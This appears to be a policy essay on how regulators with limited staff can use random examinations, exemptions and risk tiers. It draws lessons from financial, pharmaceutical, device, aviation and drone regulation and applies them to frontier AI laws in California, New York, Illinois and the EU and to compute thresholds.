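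Random selection solves both problems. If examiners pick 100 firms by lottery and find breaches at 20, the true rate across the industry is probably between about 12% and 28%. They can also check whether the breaches occurred at firms ranked as safe. The US tax authority audits a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve the formula it uses to pick returns for ordinary audits.

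Lotteries also make selection harder to manipulate. A firm that knows the ranking's criteria can lower its score, for example by splitting a product among several companies. If the supervisor never examines low-scoring firms, no penalty can deter them.

But random examinations at a realistic scale are much more useful for gathering information than for deterrence. If the supervisor sets aside a tenth of its 400 yearly examinations for random selection, it needs two and a half years to complete a sample of 100. A low-ranked firm's chance of selection in any one year is 0.8%, so the penalty in the earlier example would have to exceed $12.5 million to deter it. A tenth seems reasonable for a mature supervisor. A new one has no data behind its ranking, so it has good reason to start with a larger share.

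### The staff of AI supervisors

The public bodies responsible for AI are small compared with the SEC or the FDA. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models, reported more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and people who promote AI research. If half of them were examiners who each completed four examinations a year, the office could complete about 250 a year. That would be ample for the 20 or so developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, but if the office had to cover 15,000 developers, many of them outside the EU, it could examine each one only once every 60 years.

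The government set up the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, to test models by agreement with their developers, which does not give it the power to examine a firm. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, while the SEC spent $497 million on examinations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Congress should create a new expert agency, because the federal government is relying on laws written for other purposes.

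Several states have acted in the meantime. California and New York require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to state officials. In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York they go to the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check the companies' claims. Reports are an easy way to learn about a few large companies, but officials still have to read them, and the same report from the Carnegie Endowment treats sorting incident reports as one of the main design problems. Thousands of small firms filing reports could easily overwhelm an office with a handful of analysts.

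Money alone would not be enough to hire more examiners, because the people who understand frontier AI have other job offers. By the time the Carnegie report came out in November 2026, one member of its writing group had joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another had joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of its advisory group, had joined OpenAI.

### Can software multiply examiners?

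Supervisors could examine more firms if AI did much of the work, and some already use it. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, who work at S&P Global and a government technology company, report that Italy's securities regulator cut the time for an analysis from four hours to ten minutes by using software to look for misleading environmental claims in bond documents. One central bank uses an AI agent to flag risks at the firms the bank supervises. The agent cut a week-long review to less than a day and found issues that human reviewers might have missed.

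Time saved on one task doesn't carry over to the whole examination, however. If software speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, examiners can complete

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as many examinations. The Italian tool is 24 times as fast as a person. If reading documents takes up half of an examination and software does it 24 times as fast, examiners complete 1.9 times as many, and coverage in the first example rises from 8% to about 15%. Even instant reading would only double it. To reach 34%, roughly what it takes to deter the company with $300,000, software would have to speed up four-fifths of the work by the same factor. The remaining fifth would include interviews, arguments with the firm about the findings and checks on whether it has fixed the problem. Bank supervisors at the Federal Reserve have already fallen behind on that last job, and software that finds more problems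 will give them more fixes to check.

Supervisors have also been slow to adopt these tools. Fernández and colleagues cite a December 2025 study of 148 financial supervisors around the world. Only 2% had generative AI in sustained use, 16% had deployed it in a limited way, 16% were running pilots, 30% were exploring it, and 36% said it was not yet applicable to their work. By comparison, 30% of financial firms said they had fully deployed it. Fifty-four percent of the supervisors said they lacked the ability to assess AI-based tools and models, which is the main skill an AI supervisor would need.

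The supervisors' reasons are that they worry about the security of confidential data, run old computer systems, lack staff who can build and maintain AI tools, and must be able to defend their decisions in court. The survey is a year old and models have improved a lot since, but better models don't remove these obstacles. A new supervisor of AI developers could hire technical staff from the start and would have no old systems to replace. But the firms it examines will have the same AI tools, and can use them to produce flawless compliance records for tests they never ran.

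Software could help a supervisor most with models that are already public. A supervisor can download an open-weight model and run automated tests, such as whether it will help with a cyberattack, without sending anyone to the developer's office or even knowing who the developer is. It could plausibly screen thousands of models a year this way and assign its examiners to those with the worst results. This screening would miss the company with the forty clinics, because it has never published its model. To test that model, the supervisor would first have to find the company and have the power to demand access.

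## Exempting small firms, and what happens among the exempt

A supervisor with too many firms can ask the legislature to exempt a class of them from some or all duties. In the example of 100 examiners and 5,000 firms, exempting 4,000 firms would raise coverage of the rest from 8% to 40%. But the exempt firms keep operating, and officials are less likely to notice when something goes wrong. Financial, drug and aviation regulators have all exempted large groups of small operators. Some of these exemptions have done little harm, but one preceded an outbreak that killed 64 people.

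### Advisers that moved to the states

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, moved mid-sized investment advisers, those managing between $25 million and $100 million, from federal to state supervision. Many of them would have to register with one or more states instead of the SEC, according to an SEC bulletin for investors. Advisers in New York stayed with the SEC because that state did not examine advisers.

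According to InvestmentNews' *Fewer advisers than expected switch to state oversight*, the transfer was meant to make room for the private fund advisers that the same law had put under SEC supervision. About 2,100 advisers moved. Others closed, merged or outgrew the limit before the change was complete. The SEC still had 10,754 registered advisers at the start of 2013, so the transfer would have raised its coverage by about a fifth if the SEC had taken on no new firms. Most of the remaining advisers were small, and Financial Planning reported that nearly 60% had ten or fewer non-clerical employees.

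The *IA Switch Report* (2013) by NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, calls the transfer one of the most significant achievements in the association's history, but clients may have been less satisfied with it. In *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (2019), Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar found that the probability of a complaint against advisers that moved rose by 30% to 40% of its usual level, relative to those that stayed under the SEC. If 1% of advisers would normally have drawn a complaint, 1.3% to 1.4% of those that moved would have drawn one.

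Complaints are an imperfect measure of harm, since clients may not notice bad advice. But Charoenwong and colleagues found that complaints rose more where state regulators had fewer resources. Advisers also responded more to the weaker oversight if they had past complaints, more conflicts of interest or offices far from the regulator. Both patterns are what one would expect if weaker supervision caused the rise. The transfer reduced the SEC's workload by moving advisers to the states, some of which could not handle the extra work.

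Dodd-Frank also lets advisers file a short form with the SEC instead of registering if they advise only venture capital funds or manage less than $150 million in private funds. Laws against fraud still apply to them, and the SEC can examine them but does not do so routinely. Venture capital advisers have no size limit, but the funds they advise can generally borrow no more than 15% of their capital, for at most 120 days. With so little debt, even a fund that lost all its investors' money would be unlikely to bring down a bank.

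### Archegos

The exemption for family offices has no such limit on borrowing. A family office manages the wealth of a single family. To qualify, it must serve only family clients, be owned by them, be controlled by the family and not offer its services to the public. It doesn't have to register with the SEC or file even the short form, however much money it manages. The reasoning is that the law on advisers exists to protect clients, and a rich family can protect itself.

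Archegos Capital Management was the family office of Bill Hwang, whose previous hedge fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. According to the SEC, Archegos's capital grew from about $1.5 billion in March 2020 to more than $36 billion a year later. Archegos used swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the gains on a share and collects the losses, to build positions worth about $160 billion, many of them in the same few companies. Large investors normally have to disclose their shareholdings, but the disclosure rules did not cover these swaps, so each bank could see only its own dealings with Archegos. When some of the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay the banks. They lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse.

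Registration might not have prevented this. The SEC examines a typical adviser about once a decade, and the banks missed the danger even though they had their own supervisors and strong reason to check. Archegos also lied to them, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. Still, the exemption was badly designed, because serving only one family ensures that no outside client loses money but doesn't limit what the family's lenders can lose.

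An older exemption had a similar flaw. Before Dodd-Frank, advisers with fewer than fifteen clients generally did not have to register, and an entire hedge fund counted as one client.

### The compounding disaster

Compounding pharmacies alter or mix drugs for patients who cannot use the standard product, for example by leaving out an ingredient a patient is allergic to. Running a clinical trial for a syrup that one child will take would be impractical, so US law exempts compounded drugs from FDA approval. The pharmacies are regulated mainly by state boards.

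In 2012 the New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, sent vials of a steroid contaminated with fungus to clinics in 23 states. Doctors injected it into patients' spines and joints. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention eventually counted 753 infections, many of them meningitis, and 64 deaths.

The exemption was meant for pharmacists who make a drug for a named patient, which limits how many people one mistake can hurt. The New England Compounding Center made large batches, like a manufacturer, while keeping a pharmacy's exemption. Some of its orders listed invented patient names. Officials had some warning, and the FDA had sent the company a critical letter in 2006. But courts disagreed about how much of the federal law on compounding was still valid, and neither the FDA nor the state board stopped the bulk sales.

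Congress responded in 2013 by splitting compounders into two classes, named after sections of the drug law. A 503A pharmacy compounds drugs for individual prescriptions and remains under state oversight. It doesn't need FDA approval for its products and doesn't have to follow good manufacturing practice, the controls required of drug factories. A 503B outsourcing facility doesn't need approval for its products either, and it can sell stock to hospitals and clinics without a prescription for each patient. In return it must register with the FDA, follow good manufacturing practice, report its products and any serious side effects, and accept inspections scheduled by risk.

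The dividing line is sensible because it depends on how widely a drug may spread rather than on the size of the company. But registration is voluntary. A pharmacy that doesn't register is supposed to stop selling drugs without prescriptions, and enforcement depends on someone noticing if it doesn't. In the scheme's first decade, fewer than a hundred facilities were registered at any one time, while the industry estimated that there were about 7,500 specialist compounding pharmacies.

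Requiring a prescription for each patient also limits a pharmacy's reach less than it used to. When popular weight-loss drugs ran short in the early 2020s, telehealth companies issued huge numbers of prescriptions online and 503A pharmacies filled them, so one pharmacy could reach a very large number of people. The FDA received hundreds of reports of side effects, some from patients who had measured out the wrong dose.

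### Why ultralights can be exempt

Part 103 of the US aviation rules exempts ultralights, which are tiny aircraft that people fly for fun. The pilot needs no licence or medical certificate, and the aircraft needs no registration or proof that it is airworthy. To qualify, a powered ultralight must:

- carry one person, for sport or recreation only
- weigh less than 254 pounds (115 kg) when empty
- hold no more than five US gallons of fuel
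- fly no faster than 55 knots (about 63 mph) at full power in level flight
- be able to fly as slowly as 24 knots without stalling

Pilots must still fly only in daylight or twilight, give way to other aircraft, stay away from crowds and built-up areas, and get permission before entering controlled airspace near busy airports.

These conditions limit the damage directly. An ultralight flying at top speed with a full tank and a 90 kg pilot has less kinetic energy than a small car at 30 mph. It can kill its pilot, who has chosen the risk, but it carries no passengers and rarely flies over anyone else. The FAA can accept poor construction or a careless pilot because the limits hold in either case.

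People misused even this exemption. Instructors needed a second seat to teach, so the FAA permitted two-seat ultralights for training. Many owners then used them for ordinary flying, and others flew single-seaters that were too heavy to qualify. In 2004 the FAA created a new class of light aircraft with fairly modest requirements, and gave owners until early 2008 to bring their machines into it. It could tell which machines were over the limits by counting the seats and weighing the aircraft.

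An exemption is safe when the feature that qualifies someone for it also limits the damage they can do. Ultralights qualify by weighing little and venture funds by borrowing little, and both features limit damage. Family investment firms qualify because a family owns them, which does not limit damage. Requiring a named patient on each prescription works only while pharmacies make drugs in small amounts. Officials must also be able to check the limit easily, because an exemption is meant to make their visits rare.

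### Staying just below the line

Firms change their behaviour to stay exempt. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied this in France, where many labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. Such a firm must, for example, set up a works council and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, so the economists could estimate how many firms of each size there would have been without the rules. Compared with that estimate, data from 1995 to 2007 showed more firms just below 50 employees and fewer just above. More than twice as many firms had 49 employees as had 50. The economists estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour.

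Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez studied a case closer to supervision, that of Spanish firms with reported revenue around €6 million. Above that level, a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms more closely. Tax rates do not change there, but firms still bunched below it. The bunching was stronger in industries whose sales leave more of a paper trail, where closer monitoring is more likely to catch a false return. So closer supervision alone, without any new rule, can make firms want to stay small or at least look small.

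Training compute is easier to manipulate than a headcount. A developer chooses the size of a training run in advance, and outsiders usually can't measure it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions a law would have to settle, such as whether to count compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat work after a failed run. They expect developers to exploit such ambiguities to keep models just under a threshold. They also warn that the resulting audits of training practices would use up officials' time without making anyone safer. Bunching would be hard to find in today's data because so few models are near the thresholds.

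### Frontier laws as exemptions for everyone else

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI that exempt nearly every AI developer. All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Large frontier developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and send officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must only publish basic facts about each new model, report serious safety incidents and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. As written, New York's amended law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) penalizes only large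 developers for breaking these rules. Developers below the compute threshold have no duties.

The table shows where the laws differ. It draws on the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and, for the Illinois dates, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

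| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
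| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. This resembles the family-office exemption because it depends on who trains the model and sets no limit on what the model can do. The exemption matters little as long as almost no university can afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

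Fine-tuners are probably exempt even when they start from a very large model. The California and New York definitions of a frontier developer cover a person who has used, or intends to use, 10^26 FLOP of compute to train a model. Although the laws count compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning, the natural reading is that a fine-tuner who adds 1% to someone else's training run does not qualify. Cooley is more cautious and advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

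California's legislators knew that their exemption might not last. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how easily developers can tell in advance whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Its recommendations will take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

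AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the three laws, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point. That may be true for the companies the laws cover, but the laws will produce almost no information about anyone else. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models, so state officials would have to rely on voluntary reports and the news to learn whether exempt developers had become dangerous.

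The same exemption could spread. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples. In Congress, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act uses California's definition of a frontier model, according to Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The sponsors had not formally introduced the draft when the legal research group LawAI wrote about it.

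### The EU's relief for open models

The EU's AI Act covers many more developers because some duties apply to all general-purpose models, and European Commission guidance sets the threshold for these at roughly 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights, architecture and usage information, need not write technical documentation for the authorities or prepare an information pack for companies that build on the model. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify. Developers that do qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

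The relief ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest that presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

The rationale for the relief is that anyone can inspect a published model, so the developer has less to explain. But documentation on Hugging Face is thin, so a fine-tuner may have a model's weights without knowing how its developer tested it. Openness doesn't limit damage either, since nobody can recall published weights. That leaves the systemic-risk threshold to limit damage, and it works only as well as training compute predicts danger.

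### Whether a small developer can do only small harm

That link is getting weaker. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that matched the company's full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1's release. They think it unlikely that o3-mini's training crossed 10^26 FLOP. Models like these also improve when they use more compute on each question, and a training threshold does not count that compute.

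Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training compute a developer could save with various techniques. They estimate that distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and similar methods save up to about tenfold, so a developer might match a 10^26 FLOP model with a training run of about 10^25. Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute when the model answers questions can usually replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. They derived these figures from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes, so the true savings could be quite different. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amendments of March 2026 removed that provision.

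A developer's revenue is an even worse guide to what its model can do. It might indicate how many people use the developer's products, which matters a lot for accidents. The company that sells a writing assistant to forty clinics can hurt only those clinics' patients. A patient who gets the wrong drugs could still be badly hurt, but the small number of patients limits the total harm, much as a prescription limits the harm from a compounding error. Officials could base an exemption on how many people depend on a product and how badly a mistake could hurt them.

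When a fine-tuner publishes a capable model without its safeguards, however, the damage from misuse depends on what the model can do and who downloads it, not on whether the fine-tuner is a company with $500 million in revenue or a student.

Archegos was dangerous because of what it had borrowed. It controlled a little over four dollars of shares for each dollar of its own. Similarly, a developer who fine-tunes an existing model for 1% of its original training cost controls the whole model. Coverage under the US state laws depends mostly on what developers themselves spend and earn, so it doesn't account for this borrowed capability.

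An exemption for fine-tuners would be safer if it depended on the abilities of the model they start from. Anyone could freely modify and publish a model that tested below a certain level in areas such as biology or hacking, but even a very small developer would have some duties when working with a model above that level. The Center for Data Innovation wants something similar for the frontier laws, arguing that Congress should have CAISI write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

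The main difficulty is measuring what a model can do. The FAA can weigh an ultralight, but tests of a model may miss some of its abilities, and the model may do better after someone fine-tunes it or connects it to other software. A limit on the number of users would not help with published models, which anyone can copy.

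## Setting duties by size or by risk

An exemption splits an industry into firms with duties and firms without them. Most regulators want finer divisions, so they sort firms or activities into tiers, each with its own duties and level of supervision. A tier can depend on how big a firm is or on what it does. Size is easy to look up, but activity is usually a better guide to how much harm a firm could cause.

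### Banks sorted by assets

US bank supervisors mostly set duties by size. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of each bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small, well capitalised and well managed. In 2018, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the size limit for the longer cycle from $1 billion in assets to $3 billion. For every 300 banks that move to the longer cycle, examiners have 100 fewer examinations to do each year. A badly run small bank stays on the 12-month cycle, so the schedule also depends partly on conduct.

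The same law also relaxed the rules for much larger banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had required stricter standards for every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. These covered capital, liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly) and stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a bad recession. The 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories and put most banks in that range in the category with the lightest requirements.

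Silicon Valley Bank was in the lightest category. It took deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds. Its assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed the bank first.

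### Did the lighter tier cause the failure?

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review published seven weeks later (Federal Reserve, 2023). He blamed the bank's board and managers, the relaxation, and supervisors, who had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and done too little about the ones they found. According to a passage quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), stricter requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient. By the review's estimate, under the old liquidity rule the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17% short in February 2023.

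American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* disputes this reading, complaining that the Fed blamed the 2018 reform instead of inflation and its own interest-rate rises. The review also found that supervisors had become less assertive. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls this one of the review's most interesting but "most nebulous" conclusions. Barr was not a neutral judge because, as KQED notes, he had replaced Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes.

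Higher interest rates caused the losses, but they hit every bank with long-term bonds, and most of those banks survived. However, the withdrawals over the two days would have reached about 85% of the bank's deposits, and no ordinary liquidity rule prepares a bank for that. Relaxing the rules probably made the failure somewhat more likely without being its main cause.

Silicon Valley Bank's case shows more clearly that size tiers can react slowly. The bank passed $100 billion in assets in 2021 and moved to a supervisory team for larger banks. That team issued its first ratings in August 2022, and the Fed's first stress test of the bank was due in 2024, a year after the bank failed. Its total assets also didn't reflect its unusual reliance on uninsured deposits. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the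 first sign of trouble. A tier based on uninsured deposits or rapid growth could have singled out the bank while it was still much smaller.

### Medical devices and simple laboratory tests

The FDA sorts medical devices by the harm they could do, regardless of who makes them. Class I covers devices such as bandages, which most manufacturers can sell without asking the FDA first. Class II includes powered wheelchairs and infusion pumps. Their makers must usually show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III includes replacement heart valves and other devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them. The FDA must approve each of these, normally based on clinical trials.

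The manufacturer first matches its product to a type on the FDA's list, and the match depends partly on what the manufacturer claims the product is for. A wristband sold for counting steps is not a medical device, but one sold for detecting an irregular heartbeat is class II. A device unlike anything on the list starts in class III, however harmless it looks, until the manufacturer persuades the FDA to move it down.

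Hip replacements with metal balls and sockets show what can happen when a regulator reviews a high-risk device under rules meant for lower-risk ones. They were formally class III, but for years the FDA let manufacturers sell them through the easier class II route, without clinical trials. In 2010 DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, recalled its ASR hips, which surgeons had implanted in about 93,000 patients worldwide. About one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle claims in the United States. In 2016 the FDA began requiring full approval for this type of hip.

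Laboratory rules go further in freeing low-risk work from supervision. Under a 1988 US law, a laboratory's duties depend on the most difficult test it performs. The FDA classes a test as "waived" if it is so simple that a mistake is unlikely or would do little harm, as with urine dipsticks. A laboratory that runs only waived tests must get a certificate, pay a fee and follow the manufacturer's instructions, but it needs no qualified staff and faces no routine inspections. About three-quarters of US laboratories are in this group, many of them in doctors' offices and pharmacies.

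This saves a lot of work, but when inspectors visited a sample of waived laboratories in the early 2000s, about one in five was skipping quality checks that the manufacturer required. A laboratory that modifies a waived test, for example by using a different kind of sample, moves into the most demanding group for that test, because the evidence that the test was safe in unskilled hands applied only to the original version. Likewise, if someone fine-tunes an AI model, its earlier safety tests apply only to the original version.

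### Private, charter and airline flying

US aviation rules depend heavily on who is on board. The owner of a business jet can fly friends in it under Part 91, which requires a licensed pilot and an airworthy aircraft but no company certificate. If the owner charters the same jet to paying strangers, the flight normally comes under Part 135, and the operator needs an FAA certificate, a training programme, drug testing and limits on pilots' working hours. Scheduled airlines operate under Part 121, which also requires dispatchers who share responsibility for each flight with the captain and, generally, more experienced co-pilots. The duties increase because a stranger who buys a ticket can't judge the pilot or the aircraft.

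An official can't tell which part of the rules applies by looking at a jet on the runway, and some operators exploit this by disguising charters as private flights. In 2019 the footballer Emiliano Sala died when a small American-registered aircraft crashed in the English Channel. The pilot, who also died, had no commercial licence and was not allowed to carry paying passengers. A British court later jailed the man who had arranged the flight. Illegal charters are hard to find because the evidence is usually in contracts and bank accounts, and passengers may not know they are on one.

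### A drone that outgrows its tier

European drone rules set duties by both weight and activity in unusual detail, and treat commercial and leisure flights alike. They divide flights into three categories. Pilots need no prior permission for "open" flights, but need a declaration or authorisation for "specific" ones. For "certified" flights, the drone itself usually needs a certificate, as a passenger aircraft does. Labels from C0 to C4 on new drones show which open-category rules apply. The table follows the answers in *Drones (UAS)*, published by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA.

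| Drone or flight | Where it can fly | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| C0, under 250 g | Almost anywhere except over crowds | Register if it has a camera and is not a toy |
| C1, under 900 g | Mostly away from bystanders, never over crowds | Register, train online and pass an exam |
| C2, under 4 kg | At least 30 m from bystanders, or 5 m in slow mode | Register and pass a further exam |
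| C3 or C4, under 25 kg | At least 150 m from built-up areas, with no bystanders in range | Register, train online and pass an exam |
| Specific category | Within the limits of a declaration or authorisation | Declare a standard type of flight, or get authorisation |
| Certified category | Within the limits of its certificates | Get the drone certified |

Suppose a surveyor photographs roofs with a 249-gram drone. Because the drone has a camera, she must register herself and put her registration number on the drone. If she replaces it with an 800-gram drone, she must also pass an online exam. The new drone broadcasts its position and her registration number to anyone nearby with a receiver. Dronespots' *Drone laws in Europe* notes that manufacturers build this feature, called remote identification, into C1, C2 and C3 drones. If she buys a 3-kilogram drone, she must pass another exam to fly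 it in towns and must keep it 30 metres from bystanders.

Then she gets a contract to inspect a pipeline that runs well out of sight. That normally puts her in the specific category, whatever the drone weighs. If the flight fits one of the regulation's standard scenarios and her drone is suitably labelled, she sends the national aviation authority a declaration and waits for it to confirm receipt. Otherwise she must apply for authorisation, using either EASA's existing risk assessment for a common type of flight or her own. If her firm grows, it can ask the authority to assess the whole organisation, and may then be allowed to authorise its own flights. She would reach the certified category only with much riskier flights. The drone manufacturer EagleNXT gives the example of carrying dangerous goods.

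Most of these limits are easy for her to understand and for officials to check with a scale, a label or a measuring tape. But weight measures only some risks well. A heavier drone does more damage if it falls on someone, but even a 200-gram drone can spy on a military base. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026), published in February in response to new security threats, includes plans to require registration and remote identification for drones above 100 grams, according to Unmanned Airspace. EASA included similar changes in a draft regulation in June. According to DroneXL (2026), the draft would extend these requirements to nearly every camera drone in Europe and require their operators to complete training.

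### The FAA's rule for flights out of sight

American drone pilots must normally keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. Companies that deliver goods over longer distances have generally needed a Part 135 certificate, the same kind that charter airlines hold. Only seven had one when the FAA published its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026). A tier with overly demanding requirements can thus keep useful services off the market, and that harm gets less attention than an accident.

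In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, with two tiers. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, lower-risk operators would need only a permit, which the agency could issue quickly. Higher-risk operators would need a certificate, and the FAA would review their plans thoroughly before granting one. They would also need a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and addressing hazards. All operators would have to use remote identification and get approval for the area where they fly. The proposal sorts areas into five categories by population density, with more restrictions in denser areas.

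Under a permit, a delivery drone could weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and an agricultural one up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg), according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Another law firm, Pillsbury, reports limits of 100 drones for a delivery company and 25 for farming or surveying. These fleet limits make a firm's size matter again in a system based on activity. This is sensible because total risk grows with the number of flights. If one flight in a million injures somebody, a company with 1,000 drones making ten flights a day each will injure someone about every 100 days, while a company with ten drones will do so about once in 27 years.

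The rule was still not final on 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the text since 10 July and the legal deadline was 7 December. One contested provision would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comment on this provision in January, and the GAO later found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions.

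### The EU's two tiers for AI models

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models mainly by training compute, with thresholds at about 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model in the lower tier must normally also be able to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. It had first proposed a lower figure, but raised it after finding that its examples below 10^23 FLOP were research models from non-commercial groups.

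Whether a model falls in the tier depends on its range of tasks as well as its training compute. A system that only transcribes speech or only plays chess stays outside even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. In exceptional cases, a model below the compute threshold can fall inside if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

Developers of models in the upper tier, those with "systemic risk", must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before they start.

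A developer that thinks its model does not belong in the upper tier must supply the evidence, such as test results, and comply with that tier's duties while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as an argument, because it treats them as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that the model poses none. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so a model that would have been in the upper tier one year might not be the next.

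The Commission can also move a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP into the higher tier, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Act's criteria include the model's abilities and its reach. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. But someone must first notice the model, because an unfamiliar model trained with little compute starts in the lower tier or outside both, unlike an unfamiliar medical device, which starts in the highest class.

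### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the best argument for basing duties on compute at all. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, which can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they fail. A developer can calculate compute easily before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without learning trade secrets. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small developers.

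Heim and Koessler nonetheless call compute a crude proxy for risk. They would use it only to decide which developers must notify a regulator and which models need closer study, such as tests for dangerous abilities. The results of that study would determine what safeguards the developer needs. Precautions could apply as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold, but the regulator should be able to remove them if they prove unnecessary. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold would then face little more than some paperwork and testing.

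A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because nobody looks at it. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that many improvements raise performance a lot without adding to training compute. Heim and Koessler replied that her critique lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. Their reply is fair where crossing the threshold leads only to a closer look, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model that never crosses it. They themselves report that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. By that estimate, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

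Caputo (2025) took the objection further in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. He argued that companies were getting less out of larger training runs and turning to "reasoning" models, which spend more compute on each answer. He expected progress to come from more companies and in less predictable ways. The 10^25 FLOP threshold would then miss important models, yet the EU's AI Office would have to rely on it heavily because the office lacks the staff to test every general-purpose model. His suggestion that larger training runs were reaching a limit looks weaker now that developers have passed 10^26 FLOP, but he was right that a model's abilities depend on much more than its training run.

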